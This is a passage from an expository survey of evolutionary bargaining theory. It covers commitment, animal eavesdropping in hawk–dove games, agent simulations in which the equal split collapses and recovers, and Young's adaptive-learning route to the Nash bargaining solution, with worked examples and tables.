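In an earlier paper on the same choice, Güth and Ritzberger (1999) found that when uncertainty is small enough, committing is dominant, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other party does. When the size of the surplus varies more widely, the outcome depends on the shape of the distribution and on how much the parties dislike risk. The later paper also considers a weaker kind of commitment, which settles only who makes the first offer. This approximately restores the more balanced Nash bargaining solution. Some commitment occurs in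 every version, despite the risk of breakdown and the value of waiting for information.

### When evolution selects the rules

Evolution can also act on the rules by which people bargain. Güth (1998), in *Sequential versus independent commitment*, compared two rules. In ultimatum bargaining, a proposer first names a division, and a responder then either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A rational responder accepts almost any offer, so the proposer can take nearly everything. Under the other rule, the parties commit independently, and the payoffs are more balanced.

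Güth used an indirect evolutionary analysis. He first worked out how rational parties would bargain under every possible combination of rules. He then treated the resulting payoffs as evolutionary success and looked for the rules that are evolutionarily stable. Individuals bargain rationally in each encounter, and selection acts only on the rules they bargain under.

Güth found that ultimatum bargaining requires considerable uncertainty about the size of the pie, but not the maximum. The responder in an ultimatum game is the flexible party, who adjusts to a claim the other party has already made, and the proposer fully exploits that flexibility. So the most one-sided pairing of commitment and flexibility survives only at intermediate levels of uncertainty. A possible explanation is that a party who holds back learns nothing useful when the pie is already known, while a party who claims first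 when the pie could be almost any size will often ask for too much. More uncertainty doesn't steadily favour flexible bargainers in Güth's model, and Ellingsen's phrase "sufficiently noisy" shouldn't be read as a claim that it always does.

Güth returned to the two rules in *Evolution in Imperfect Commitment Bargaining* (Fischer, Güth and Pull, 2003). A single parameter connects the ultimatum game, where only the proposer can commit early, to a game in which both parties commit at once and get roughly equal shares. In between, early commitment gives the proposer some but not all of the power. Each party is either a strategic type, who reacts to the other side's early commitment, or an ignorant type, who neglects it. Fischer and colleagues compare the two types' payoffs to derive which type is evolutionarily stable.

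Ignorance can work much like obstinacy. Suppose that, at the ultimatum end of the range, the responder treats the game as if both sides were moving at once and insists on half. If the proposer knows this, her best claim is also half, and the responder gets 0.5. A strategic responder would get almost nothing, because the proposer can count on him to accept whatever is left. But if the proposer has already claimed 0.9, the ignorant responder gets nothing, while a strategic one would have taken the remaining 0.1. An ignorant responder discourages greedy claims only if the proposer can tell that he is ignorant.

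Fischer and colleagues wanted to explain why participants in bargaining experiments might overlook subtle features such as the order of moves, as some researchers suspect they do. Economists would usually treat this as a mistake, but a habit of ignoring that the other side moved first could persist if it made people harder to exploit.

### Animals that watch each other fight

Biologists have studied a similar mixture of fixed and flexible types in animal conflict. In the hawk–dove game, two animals compete for a resource of value v. Hawks always fight and doves never do. A hawk takes the resource from a dove, and two doves each have an even chance of getting it. When two hawks meet, the winner gets v and the loser gets −c, so each earns (v − c)/2 on average. If c exceeds v, hawks settle at a share v/c of the population and doves make up the rest.

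Johnstone (2001), in *Eavesdropping and animal conflict*, added a flexible type, the eavesdropper, which backs down from an opponent that won its last encounter and fights one that lost. Johnstone found that eavesdropping leads to more fighting. According to Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals*, researchers have observed animals watching others' fights in species from Siamese fighting fish to nightingales, and many of them had expected the habit to reduce violence by helping animals avoid dangerous rivals.

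Baker, Dall and Rankin (2012), in *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict*, restate his model and give formulas for the population it settles on. When animals meet at random, these imply the following shares:

- hawks: v/c
- eavesdroppers: 8v(c − v) / (c(c + 8v))
- doves: (c − v) / (c + 8v)

Eavesdroppers replace only doves, so hawks are exactly as common as they would be without eavesdroppers. The eavesdroppers' share peaks at one half, when the harm from losing a fight is four times the value of the resource. The next table shows the case where the harm is twice the value, with v = 1 and c = 2.

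| | Hawks | Doves | Eavesdroppers | Encounters that become fights | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without eavesdroppers | 50% | 50% | none | 25% | 0.25 |
| With eavesdroppers | 50% | 10% | 40% | 44% | 0.06 |

Eavesdroppers cause part of the extra fighting. A dove always backs down, but an eavesdropper attacks any opponent that has just lost, and half of its opponents have. Responsive bargainers do something similar when they take 0.7 from anyone who asks for only 0.3. But eavesdroppers also avoid some fights by backing down from recent winners. In the example, animals behave aggressively 70% of the time. If they did so regardless of the opponent, 49% of encounters would become fights, instead of 44%.

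Johnstone also points out that eavesdroppers change the incentives of other animals. An animal that wins one encounter is more likely to win the next, because an eavesdropper will back down from it. This "effectively adds to the value of the contested resource", as quoted in Scientific American. A reputation for winning is therefore worth fighting for, and it exists only because some animals respond to it. This is the closest parallel in biology to Ellingsen's claim that flexibility attracts greed, but it is limited because the share of animals that always fight doesn't rise.

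An eavesdropper also knows less than a responsive bargainer. It sees how the opponent's last encounter ended, which only roughly predicts what the opponent will do next. In the example, about 69% of hawks, 38% of eavesdroppers and 6% of doves won their last encounter. So eavesdroppers sometimes attack a hawk that has just lost to another hawk, and sometimes back down from a dove that happened to win.

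Baker and colleagues then let eavesdroppers misread the outcome of the last encounter. In a version of the model where each genotype produces a mixture of the three types, fighting falls back to the level without eavesdroppers when they read the outcome no better than chance. Among unrelated animals, errors can even make eavesdropping more common if fights do fairly little harm, because two eavesdroppers who would otherwise have fought each other sometimes back down by mistake.

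The outcome also depends on who meets whom. In Baker and colleagues' model, animals meet relatives, who tend to share their type, more often than they would by chance. When the resource is valuable compared with the harm from fighting, eavesdropping is most common at intermediate levels of relatedness. At high levels, doves replace the other types and fighting stops. When each of the three types has its own genotype, eavesdroppers can make a population more peaceful than it would be without them, but only if fights do little harm, relatedness is moderate and the eavesdroppers' information is almost worthless.

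## Mutation and imitation: how the equal split breaks down and returns

When everyone knows the size of the pie, a population with a majority of fair types can withstand any small group of newcomers. In practice, though, people keep trying new demands and copy each other based on a few observations. Economists have simulated populations of Ellingsen's types to see how the equal split fares over time. It does well when agents never try anything at random, but much less well when they occasionally do.

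### A thousand agents and no mutation

Carpenter (2002), in *Evolutionary Models of Bargaining*, compared two methods of studying how bargaining conventions evolve. One calculates equilibria numerically from a standard learning equation, and the other simulates a finite population of agents who meet and bargain. He applied both to three variations of a common model: one where agents randomly experiment with different demands, one where similar agents meet more often than by chance, and one that includes sophisticated agents. The simulations usually selected the same equilibria as the calculations, but the exact shares of the types often differed.

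Dawid and Dermietzel describe Carpenter's simulation of Ellingsen's types, which has 1,000 agents and no mutations. The program sets each type's share in the next period directly from its average payoff in the current one, rather than having agents choose whom to copy. This is close to the replicator equation. In most cases the simulated population follows the replicator dynamics closely, at about the same speed and to the same outcome. It reaches the equal split only if it has a certain minimum share of fair types.

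A short calculation suggests why this minimum exists. Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of 12 types: the responsive type and obstinate types who demand 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to the whole pie. In the standard demand game, responsive types earn 0.50 on average, fair types earn 0.29, and no obstinate type earns more than 0.30. Responsive types therefore multiply fastest while modest types remain to exploit. Once only fair, responsive and whole-pie types are left, the outcome again depends on whether fair types outnumber responsive ones.

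### A hundred agents who copy and experiment

Dawid and Dermietzel built a simulation in which chance plays a larger role. They described it in a 2004 working paper, which a journal published in 2006. Each run starts with 100 agents in a random mix of the same 12 types and lasts 50,000 periods. In each period, every agent bargains with one randomly chosen partner. If their claims add up to no more than the pie, they divide all of it in proportion to their claims, so each agreement gives the two an average of 0.5.

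Occasionally, an agent updates its type by copying another agent's. Dawid and Dermietzel tried two ways of choosing whom to copy. Under proportional selection, an agent's chance of being copied is proportional to its average payoff since it last updated. Under tournament selection, the updating agent looks at a random group of k agents and copies the one with the highest average payoff, breaking ties at random. A k of 5 resembles a person knowing how a few acquaintances are doing. When k is 100, the group is the whole population, so every updating agent copies the best performer overall.

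When agents update also varies. In some simulations, all agents update at once, every 5 or every 50 periods. In others, each agent updates independently with a probability of 1/5 or 1/50 in each period, which Dawid and Dermietzel call continuous updating. Whenever an agent updates, it has a 1% chance of adopting one of the 12 types at random instead of the type it would have copied. With 100 agents updating together, this produces about one mutation per round of updating.

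Dawid and Dermietzel first left out the responsive type. The population quickly reached the equal split, with nearly everyone demanding half, and stayed there apart from small deviations caused by mutations. This happened regardless of how often agents updated, whether they updated at the same time, and how many others they observed.

That is a better record than the replicator dynamics usually achieve without mutation. According to *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split*, those dynamics lead to fair division from about 62% of random starting mixes. The share is higher if similar agents tend to meet, and fair division is also considerably more robust in spatial models. Mutation probably explains much of the difference. Under the replicator equation, a population that settles on an unequal pair of demands, such as 0.3 and 0.7, stays there. In a population of 100 with steady mutation,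 chance can eventually dislodge such a pair, but the equal split is much harder to dislodge.

### From fair division to collapse and back

Adding the responsive type rules out all the stable unequal divisions in the mathematical analysis, but in the simulations it repeatedly causes the equal split to collapse. Dawid and Dermietzel closely follow one example, in which selection is proportional and all agents update every 50 periods.

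For almost 20,000 periods, nearly everyone in this population is a fair type. Then a few mutations introduce responsive types. Some agents who demand 0.2 appear briefly, and responsive types benefit because they get 0.8 from such an agent, while a fair type gets about 0.71. Responsive types then spread further by drift until they make up a substantial part of the population. The change doesn't show in the agents' agreements, because fair and responsive types still split the pie equally whenever they meet.

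At about period 23,000, mutation produces a small group of agents who demand the whole pie. They get all of it from every responsive agent they meet, so others copy them, and they quickly displace both the responsive and the fair types. Soon almost every encounter ends in disagreement, and the average payoff is close to zero. The collapse lasts almost 10,000 periods. Dawid and Dermietzel suggest that one period could stand for less than a day, but at one encounter a day the collapse would last about 27 years.

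When nobody is earning anything, a single agreement can change the whole population. Suppose a mutant who demands 0.8 meets one who demands 0.2, and no other agent has earned anything since the last update. Under proportional selection, every agent then copies one of these two, and about 80% copy the one who demands 0.8. Dawid and Dermietzel observed many short-lived populations like this, in which some agents demand more than half and the rest demand exactly what is left.

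Responsive types spread again in these populations because a responsive newcomer earns more than either obstinate type, as in the earlier example with demands of 0.3 and 0.7. Whole-pie demanders then spread too, and the population collapses once more. This cycle repeats until a collapse happens to end with fair types dominant. For example, if two fair mutants are the first to reach an agreement, everyone may copy them. In Dawid and Dermietzel's example, the equal split then lasted until the end of the simulation.

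The number and length of these phases varied considerably between simulations, but Dawid and Dermietzel found the alternation itself to be very robust. They compare it to Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or exploit the other. Efficient behaviour also breaks down in that game, and a period of turmoil and low payoffs follows before efficiency returns. They conclude that the equal split is "by no means a 'done deal'" if agents know enough about their opponents to respond to them.

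### How much of this is luck

When fair and responsive types earn the same, an updating agent in effect copies somebody at random, so chance alone can change the mix of types. If 80 of the 100 agents are fair, a rough estimate from the model's rules is that the number will typically rise or fall by about four in the next round, with no tendency to return to 80.

Most responsive mutants die out, but each has about a 1 in 50 chance of spreading to half the population by luck alone. With one mutation per round and 12 types, about 83 responsive mutants appear in a 1,000-round simulation, so responsive types should reach half the population by luck once or twice per simulation. A whole-pie demander appears about every 12 rounds, or 600 periods, so a vulnerable population has little time to recover its fair majority.

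Selection also favours the responsive type, as the analysis of failed invasions showed, but only slightly. Mutants are so rare that responsive types earn less than 1% more than fair types while the equal split lasts. In a population of 100, random copying easily outweighs an advantage this small from one round to the next.

This also explains why Carpenter's simulations stayed so close to the replicator dynamics. His program sets the types' shares directly, so chance doesn't affect who copies whom, and without mutation, players who demand the whole pie don't reappear once they have died out. Dawid and Dermietzel report that varying the population size and the mutation rate within a sensible range didn't change their findings qualitatively.

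### Copying from a few or from many

A population in which everyone copies the best performer is especially unstable in one respect. When Dawid and Dermietzel let agents observe all 100 members of the population, the equal split broke down more often than under proportional selection. Even a tiny difference in payoffs can then make almost everybody switch to the same type.

Two mutations can be enough to break down the equal split in a fair population. One agent becomes responsive and another starts demanding less than half. If they meet before the next update, the responsive agent may have the highest average payoff, in which case everyone copies it. When a mutant that demands the whole pie next appears, all the other agents give way to it completely. The rule for sharing the pie makes the spread of responsiveness somewhat less likely, because fair agents also gain from meeting the agent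 that demands less than half. The responsive agent therefore has to meet that agent often enough to earn more than the luckiest fair agent.

But the population also recovers much faster. After a collapse it moves rapidly from one uniform demand to another, and every uniform obstinate population except the fair one is highly unstable. So it soon reaches the fair demand, where it tends to stay.

Dawid and Dermietzel measured the overall effect by running 20 simulations for each of 12 combinations of settings, all with tournament selection. They calculated how far each agent's actual demands were from half the pie, then averaged these distances over all agents and periods. A population that always demanded the whole pie would score 0.5. The table arranges their results by the number of payoffs an agent observes in 100 periods, which is k times the number of updates.

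| Agents observed per update (k) | Periods between updates | Payoffs observed per 100 periods | Mean deviation, simultaneous updating | Mean deviation, continuous updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 0.2192 | 0.1561 |
| 30 | 50 | 60 | 0.0826 | 0.1689 |
| 5 | 5 | 100 | 0.0886 | 0.1312 |
| 100 | 50 | 200 | 0.0334 | 0.0830 |
| 30 | 5 | 600 | 0.0770 | 0.0725 |
| 100 | 5 | 2,000 | 0.0496 | 0.0406 |

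The effect is largest when all agents update every 50 periods. The mean deviation falls from 0.2192 to 0.0826 to 0.0334 as the number of others each agent observes increases from 5 to 30 to 100. Average payoffs rise from 0.297 with 5 observed to 0.46 with 100. Since every agreement is worth 0.5 per person, these payoffs imply that about 41% of encounters end in disagreement with 5 observed and 8% with 100.

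Observing more agents reduced the deviation in all but one of the comparisons. The exception was continuous updating at an average interval of 50 periods, where the deviation rose slightly, from 0.1561 to 0.1689, as the number of agents observed (k) went from 5 to 30. This rise could easily be chance. The deviation fell to 0.0830 when k was 100.

Dawid and Dermietzel use "p-value" to mean the confidence with which the test rejects equality, so a large value is strong evidence of a difference. Their figure is one minus the ordinary p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the settings made no real difference. They print 1 for anything above 0.9999, and five of the eight comparisons between neighbouring values of k reach that level. The slight rise from 0.1561 to 0.1689 under continuous updating has a value of only 0.6410, equivalent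 to an ordinary p-value of about 0.36.

They also used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is for paired observations, although separate simulations have no obvious pairing. This hardly matters for a fall from 0.2192 to 0.0334, but matters more for a small difference such as 0.0886 versus 0.0770, which they report at 0.9570.

Their results differ from a common finding about evolutionary algorithms used for optimisation. There, copying the best too eagerly can make a population settle on a mediocre solution before it has explored the alternatives. Dawid and Dermietzel argue that bargainers don't need to explore widely, because with only 11 possible demands mutation soon produces them all. The difficulty is getting everybody to make compatible demands at the same time, and strong imitation helps. They acknowledge that the result might change with many more possible demands.

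### How often agents reconsider

Updating every 5 periods instead of every 50 usually reduced the deviation too. For agents who observe five others and update together, it fell from 0.2192 to 0.0886. Dawid and Dermietzel suggest that frequent updating lets a population leave a bad state quickly, but that can't be the whole explanation, because agents also copy and mutate ten times as often, which brings the next collapse sooner.

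The way tournaments rank agents may be part of the answer. Suppose one agent demands 0.3 in a population of fair and responsive types. A responsive agent who meets it gets 0.7 and a fair agent gets 0.625, while everyone else keeps getting 0.5. Over 50 periods, about 40% of the other agents meet it at least once, so roughly 92% of random groups of five include someone who has. The responsive type has an edge in these groups, and a tournament rewards the highest earner however small the lead. Over 5 periods, only about 5% meet it and 22% of groups include one of them, so the responsive type's small advantage has less effect.

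Frequent updating has a drawback when everyone copies the best performer at the same time. An average over five encounters depends heavily on luck, so the entire population may copy an agent who happened to meet the right partners. With simultaneous updating, the deviation was larger when updating was frequent, 0.0496 compared with 0.0334. Continuous updating avoids this problem because agents update at different moments, so they don't all respond to the same lucky streak. With 100 agents observed, frequent continuous updating reduced the deviation from 0.0830 to 0.0406.

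Whether simultaneous updating is better or worse therefore depends on the other settings. When intervals are long, continuous updating gives the smaller deviation if agents observe 5 payoffs, but simultaneous updating does if they observe 100. Under continuous updating, the deviation generally falls as agents observe more payoffs. The smallest deviation overall comes from simultaneous updating with 200 observations per 100 periods, a tenth of the highest number in the table.

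In all of these settings, agents can observe others without losing any payoff. Dawid and Dermietzel propose letting agents choose how often to update and how many others to observe, with a deduction from their payoff for each observation. A bargainer might then prefer to watch only a few others, even if the population would be better off with more observation.

### What the theorem leaves open

The collapses are consistent with Ellingsen's theorem, because neutral stability covers only one small group of newcomers at a time. Dawid and Dermietzel's mutations disturb the population continually, and nothing keeps the population at the safer end of the range of stable mixes, where nearly everyone is fair.

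The breakdown doesn't depend on luck either. Even an infinitely large population would lose its fair majority if every type kept arising at the same small rate. As long as fair types outnumber responsive ones, adding equal numbers of both brings their shares closer together. Selection also favors responsive types, because they do better than fair types against the few modest and greedy mutants that are always present. The ratio of responsive to fair types therefore rises every round until responsive types are at least as common. With proportional selection and Dawid and Dermietzel's mutation rate, this would take very roughly 400 rounds, or 20,000 periods if agents update every 50 periods.

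Ellingsen's conclusion that the equal split is the unique outcome holds for a population that has stopped experimenting, but it doesn't reliably predict what happens while experimentation continues. The equal split collapses through the mechanism he identified for pies of uncertain size, where flexible bargainers give greedy ones an advantage. In the simulations, mutation and drift supply the flexible bargainers even though everyone knows the size of the pie.

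Dawid and Dermietzel contrast their results with models of learners who make rare errors, where the equal split between similar bargainers is much more robust. Their own responsive agents recognise every opponent without error and without losing any payoff. If recognition reduced a responsive agent's payoff by just 1%, the loss would outweigh its advantage over fair types while mutants are rare. A large fair majority could then persist despite steady mutation in an unlimited population, but in a population of 100, chance could still end that majority.

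## Bargainers who learn from past demands, and the Nash bargaining solution

So far the bargainers have all valued the pie in the same way. We can distinguish the Nash bargaining solution from the equal split only if the two sides differ, as when employers and workers do not fear a breakdown equally. In many markets, people also can't tell an opponent's type when they meet, but they know something about how earlier deals went. A learner is a bargainer who can't observe an opponent's type and responds instead to a sample of past demands.

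Learners give greedy newcomers much less to exploit than responsive types do. A responsive type concedes the whole pie to anyone committed to demanding it. A learner chooses her claim before the encounter, based on what others demanded in the past, so the same demand ends in disagreement. She is as stubborn as an obstinate type within a single encounter and changes her claim only when the record of past demands changes.

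### Two populations and a record of past deals

The best-known model of bargainers who learn from past demands comes from the economist Peyton Young's *An evolutionary model of bargaining* (1993). In each period, a member of one population plays the demand game against a member of a separate population. Each player first looks at a random sample of the demands that the other population made in recent games. The player treats this sample as a forecast of the opponent's demand and makes the demand with the highest expected utility. Occasionally, a player makes a different demand by mistake.

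Suppose everyone on Anna's side has recently demanded x and everyone on Ben's side has demanded 1 − x. Samples of past demands then never vary, so nobody has a reason to change. Economists call this a convention. If nobody made mistakes, any division of the pie could last forever as a convention. Mistakes eventually cause every convention to give way to another, but some are harder to dislodge. As mistakes become rarer, the two populations spend nearly all their time at the division that is hardest to dislodge, which economists call stochastically stable.

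Let u and v be the utilities of the two sides, and let a and b be the number of past demands that members of each side sample. Young's stable division is the one that maximises

u(x)ᵃ · v(1 − x)ᵇ.

If both sides sample the same number of past demands, the outcome is the Nash bargaining solution. Otherwise, it is a weighted version that favours the side with the larger sample.

### How a few mistakes move a convention

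The earlier example of unequal risk aversion shows where the product comes from. Anna's side gets utility √x from a share x, and Ben's side gets utility proportional to its share. Demands come in steps of 0.01, and the convention is the equal split.

Now a few members of Ben's side mistakenly demand 0.51. Later, a member of Anna's side draws a sample in which these demands make up a fraction q. If she keeps demanding 0.50, her expected utility is √0.50 · (1 − q), because her claim fails against anyone who demands 0.51. If she demands 0.49, she gets √0.49 for certain. She switches to 0.49 once q exceeds 1 − √(0.49/0.50), which is about 1%. If several members of her side happen to draw similar samples, the record fills with demands of 0.49. Ben's side then learns that it can safely demand 0.51, and the convention shifts to 0.49 for Anna's side and 0.51 for Ben's.

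Members of Anna's side can also mistakenly demand 0.51. A member of Ben's side then gives way only when 0.50 · (1 − q) falls below 0.49, which requires q to exceed 2%. He holds out longer than a member of Anna's side would, because giving up a hundredth of the pie reduces his utility by 2% and hers by only 1%. The equal split is therefore more likely to shift against Anna's side.

The table shows how large a fraction of a sample must consist of slightly greedier demands before each side gives way.

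| Share of Anna's side | Fraction that makes Anna's side give way | Fraction that makes Ben's side give way | Likelier change in the share of Anna's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.5% | 1.3% | up |
| 0.33 | 1.53% | 1.49% | almost balanced |
| 0.50 | 1.0% | 2.0% | down |
| 0.70 | 0.7% | 3.3% | down |

The two sides are about equally hard to move when Anna's side gets a third, which is the Nash solution for these utilities. For a small step δ, moving Anna's side requires roughly a · δ · u′(x)/u(x) mistaken demands and moving Ben's requires roughly b · δ · v′(1 − x)/v(1 − x), where u′ and v′ are marginal utilities. These two numbers are equal at the division that maximises Young's product. From any other division, the change that needs the fewest mistakes is one step closer to it.

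A few unusual demands make up a smaller fraction of a larger sample, so a learner who has seen many deals doesn't back down because of them. In this way, good information works like a mild form of obstinacy. Suppose both sides value a share in proportion to its size, but Anna's side samples three times as many demands as Ben's. The product x³(1 − x) peaks at x = 3/4, so her side gets three quarters of the pie. In the example with √x, Anna's side would exactly offset its risk aversion and restore the equal split if it sampled twice as many demands as Ben's.

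The argument needs large samples and fine steps. If both sides saw only ten past demands, a single odd one would make up 10% of the sample, enough to move either side at almost any division in the table. But large samples also make the process very slow. With samples of 1,000, Anna's side gives up the equal split in the example only after seeing 11 demands of 0.51. If each bargainer makes a mistake 1% of the time and then picks one of 100 demands at random, the chance of finding 11 such demands in a given run of 1,000 encounters is less than one in a billion billion. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2018) describes waiting times as a well-known problem for models of this kind that gets worse as the population grows. Young's result describes where two populations would spend most of their time if they had long enough, but over any realistic period they may well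 stay at whatever division they started with.

### Bargainers who think one step further

Young's learners assume that the other side will keep behaving as it has. In *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999) added cleverer bargainers, who predict how an ordinary learner would reply to recent play and then make the best reply to that. They found that this is an advantage in some cases. But if everyone is equally well informed about the past, the Nash bargaining solution remains the only long-run outcome as the chance of mistakes approaches zero.

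Nax and Newton (2022), in *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run*, review this and later work and state more precisely when cleverness matters. Cleverness makes a difference only if clever people on one side have samples so small that they wrongly predict a change in the other side's behaviour. Acting on this prediction, they can push both sides to a new convention.

Suppose, in Young's model, that both sides value the pie in proportion to its size, and that members of Anna's side sample 100 past demands while members of Ben's side sample 300. Under Young's formula, Anna's side gets a quarter. Now suppose some members of Anna's side are clever and predict what Ben's side will do by sampling 100 of their own side's past demands. If a few people on Anna's side mistakenly ask for slightly more than a quarter, a clever person's sample may include two of these demands. They make up 2% of her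 sample but would make up less than 1% of a sample on Ben's side. She concludes that Ben's side is about to give way and raises her own demand. Ben's side doesn't give way yet, so at first she gets nothing. But her demand enters the record, other clever people respond to it, and eventually Ben's side sees enough higher demands to concede.

The advantage that Ben's side had from its larger sample disappears. Its weight in the formula falls from b to the smaller of a and b, so the division now maximises

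u(x)ᵃ · v(1 − x)^min(a, b).

In the example, the share of Anna's side rises from a quarter to a half. If her side were better informed, with samples of 300 against 100, it would get three quarters with or without clever members. If the samples are equal, clever members don't change the split, in line with Sáez-Martí and Weibull's result.

On this calculation, the proportion of clever people on Anna's side does not affect the long-run division, as long as her side contains both clever people and ordinary learners. When mistakes are very rare, the long-run division depends on how many of them a change requires. After those mistakes, a small clever minority may take longer to set off the change, but that delay is trivial compared with the wait for the mistakes. If everyone on Anna's side were clever, nobody there would respond directly to the demands of Ben's side, and the formula would no longer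 apply.

Conflict can also last longer when both people are clever. In an example from Nax and Newton, Alice and Bob want to make the same choice but have made different ones. If each keeps expecting the other to switch, neither does, and their choices continue to differ. Similarly, if two clever people in the demand game have both just demanded 0.7, each expects the other to come down to 0.3, so both demand 0.7 again. An outsider would take them for obstinate types. Khan and Peeters (2012), in *Cognitive hierarchies in adaptive play*, extended the idea to people who reason more steps ahead. According to Nax and Newton, whether this changes the long-run outcome depends on the same condition about small samples.

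### Why the kind of mistake matters

Young assumed that people are equally likely to make every possible mistake. In practice, people probably avoid mistakes that would lose them a lot. Economists often represent this with the logit choice rule, under which someone picks demand j with probability

exp(βπⱼ) / Σ exp(βπₗ),

where πⱼ is the expected payoff from demand j, and the sum runs over all possible demands. The larger β is, the more reliably people choose the best demand.

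This rule makes modest mistakes much more common than greedy ones in the demand game. A bargainer who asks for slightly too much loses their whole share, while one who asks for slightly too little loses only the difference. Hwang and Rey-Bellet found that the long-run division under this rule is still the Nash bargaining solution.

They found that the division is more egalitarian than the Nash solution when people make only intentional mistakes, experimenting only with demands that would benefit their own side if those demands became the convention. Hwang and Rey-Bellet explain that under the plain logit rule, some of the moves away from equality come from people on the side that loses by them. If some people on one side ask for a little less than they could get, the other side learns to ask for more. This no longer happens when people only experiment upwards. In the example, a rough calculation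 gives Anna's side about 0.35 instead of a third.

The rules of the game also matter. In a contract game, both sides name a complete division and get nothing unless they name the same one, so even claims that would leave some of the pie over end in disagreement. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* sets out which division emerges in the long run under each combination of assumptions about mistakes:

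| | Any mistake is possible | Only intentional mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| All possible mistakes equally likely | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | Nash bargaining solution |
| Costly mistakes less likely (logit) | a new "Logit bargaining solution" | Egalitarian solution |

The egalitarian solution gives both sides the same gain in utility, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the utility it would get from having the whole pie.

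The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution appears here but not in Young's demand game because different mistakes most easily upset the convention in each game. Suppose Anna's side gets a third of the pie, and some people on Ben's side mistakenly propose giving her side everything. In the contract game, a member of Anna's side has to match a proposal exactly, so she switches to the more generous one when it makes up about 37% of her sample. A proposal only slightly different from the convention would need to make up about half. Extreme offers therefore dislodge a contract most easily, and the outcome depends on how each side's current utility compares with its utility from the whole pie. In the demand game, she would need to see the extreme offer in 58% of her sample before asking for everything, but she gives up a hundredth of the pie after seeing slightly greedier demands in only 1.5%. The outcome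 there depends on these small concessions, and so on marginal utility.

Adaptation alone doesn't lead to the Nash solution. Two populations of sensible learners can settle on any of several divisions, depending on what happens when their claims don't quite match and on which mistakes they tend to make. The evidence for the Nash solution is strongest in the demand game, where it emerges both when all mistakes are equally likely and when mistakes that would lose a bargainer more are rarer.

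### When ways of learning compete

Young's model is used to find which division a given learning rule leads to, whereas Khan studies which learning rules survive. In each period of his model, every member of a single population chooses one demand and makes it of everyone else. Each then samples that period's demands and applies a behavioural rule to choose their next demand. Sometimes people skip the sample and repeat their own last demand, or copy someone who follows the same rule.

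Khan's only restriction on the rules is that if everyone in the sample demanded x, the response must be x or 1 − x. This permits a bargainer who expects others to repeat their demands and so demands 1 − x, one who expects them to adjust and so demands x, and one who imitates. If the demands in the sample differ, any response is allowed.

For a mixture of rules to last, all of them must earn the same, both now and in every situation the population might later reach. Khan proves that this can happen only if each person always repeats her own demand, whatever sample she draws, so even people whose rules respond to the past must behave as if they were hardwired. Equal earnings require particular numbers of people at each demand. If anyone might change her demand after an unusual sample, those numbers would shift and one rule would earn more than the others.

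In his own example, 16 people each follow one of three rules for responding to past demands, yet their demands never change. Ten are extreme pessimists, who claim what the highest demand in their sample would leave. The other six are either extreme optimists, who do the same with the lowest demand, or people who respond to the most common one. The pessimists demand 2/5 and the rest demand 3/5. The highest demand is 3/5, so the pessimists continue to ask for 2/5. The lowest demand and the most common one are both 2/5, so the other six continue to ask for 3/5. The pessimists always reach agreement and earn 2/5. The others agree with 10 of their 15 partners, so they earn an average of 10/15 × 3/5, which is also 2/5.

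Khan then lets one person switch to a new rule, and concludes that only the state in which everyone demands half is neutrally stable. Unequal mixes can fail his test even when the newcomer earns less than the average resident. Suppose one pessimist adopts a rule that leads her to demand 3/5. She and the others who demand 3/5 now agree with only 9 of their 15 partners and earn 0.36, while the remaining pessimists still earn 0.40. Khan counts the state as unstable because she does as well as one group of residents and the residents' earnings have become unequal. But if people who earn more become more common, the population should return to ten people demanding 2/5. This newcomer would not upset the mix under the definition of neutral stability introduced at the start.

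The argument is stronger when everyone makes the same demand. If everyone demands 0.4, a newcomer who responds with 0.6 earns 0.6 from every partner. If everyone demands 0.6, nobody earns anything until a newcomer responds with 0.4. She earns 0.4 from every partner, while each resident earns 0.6 from her alone, so she does better than the residents in any population of three or more. Newcomers can't gain an advantage this way only when everyone demands half, because 1 − 1/2 is also 1/2 and every permitted rule gives the same response.

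For the same reason, selection doesn't favor any rule once everyone demands half. Sophisticated rules then do no better than naive ones, much as responsive types do no better than fair types in Ellingsen's model. Khan's result also doesn't support equality over the Nash solution, since his bargainers all value the pie in the same way.

### Obstinate and responsive types on two different sides

When Ellingsen's types bargain across two populations, his argument no longer implies a single division, and it doesn't lead to the Nash solution either. The following calculation, which is not from his paper, shows this.

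Suppose the standing split gives x to Anna's side and 1 − x to Ben's. Each side has responsive types and obstinate types, who always demand their side's standing share. When two responsive types meet, they follow the standing split. The two sides differ, so they lack the symmetry that pointed to equal shares in a single population, and custom is the most natural guide. Every encounter ends in agreement, with Anna's side getting u(x) and Ben's getting v(1 − x). Disagreement gives both zero.

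A newcomer on Anna's side who demands the whole pie gets it from the responsive members of Ben's side and nothing from the obstinate ones. If the responsive share on Ben's side is r_B, the newcomer earns r_B · u(1) on average, and does better than the residents if

r_B > u(x) / u(1).

A newcomer on Ben's side likewise succeeds if the responsive share on Anna's side, r_A, exceeds v(1 − x) / v(1). As before, smaller greedy demands do worse. When both sides value the pie in proportion to its size and share it equally, both ratios are one half, the threshold in Ellingsen's theorem.

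A split can persist whenever the responsive shares stay below these ratios, and usually many splits meet this condition. The table shows which splits do when Anna's side has utility √x, Ben's side has utility proportional to the amount it gets, and both sides have the same responsive share.

| Responsive share on each side | Shares for Anna's side that can persist |
|---|---|
| 10% | between 0.01 and 0.90 |
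| 30% | between 0.09 and 0.70 |
| 50% | between 0.25 and 0.50 |
| 60% | between 0.36 and 0.40 |
| 62% or more | none |

With few responsive types, almost any split can last, and which one the two sides use depends on history. As responsive types become more common, the range of splits that can last narrows. At 60% it no longer includes the equal split or the Nash solution of one third. The last split to remain is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which makes the two ratios equal and gives Anna's side about 0.38. It can withstand the largest responsive share on both sides at once, but the calculation does not show that the two populations would move to it. If a whole-pie demander breaks up some other split, a long period of conflict may follow, as in Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations.

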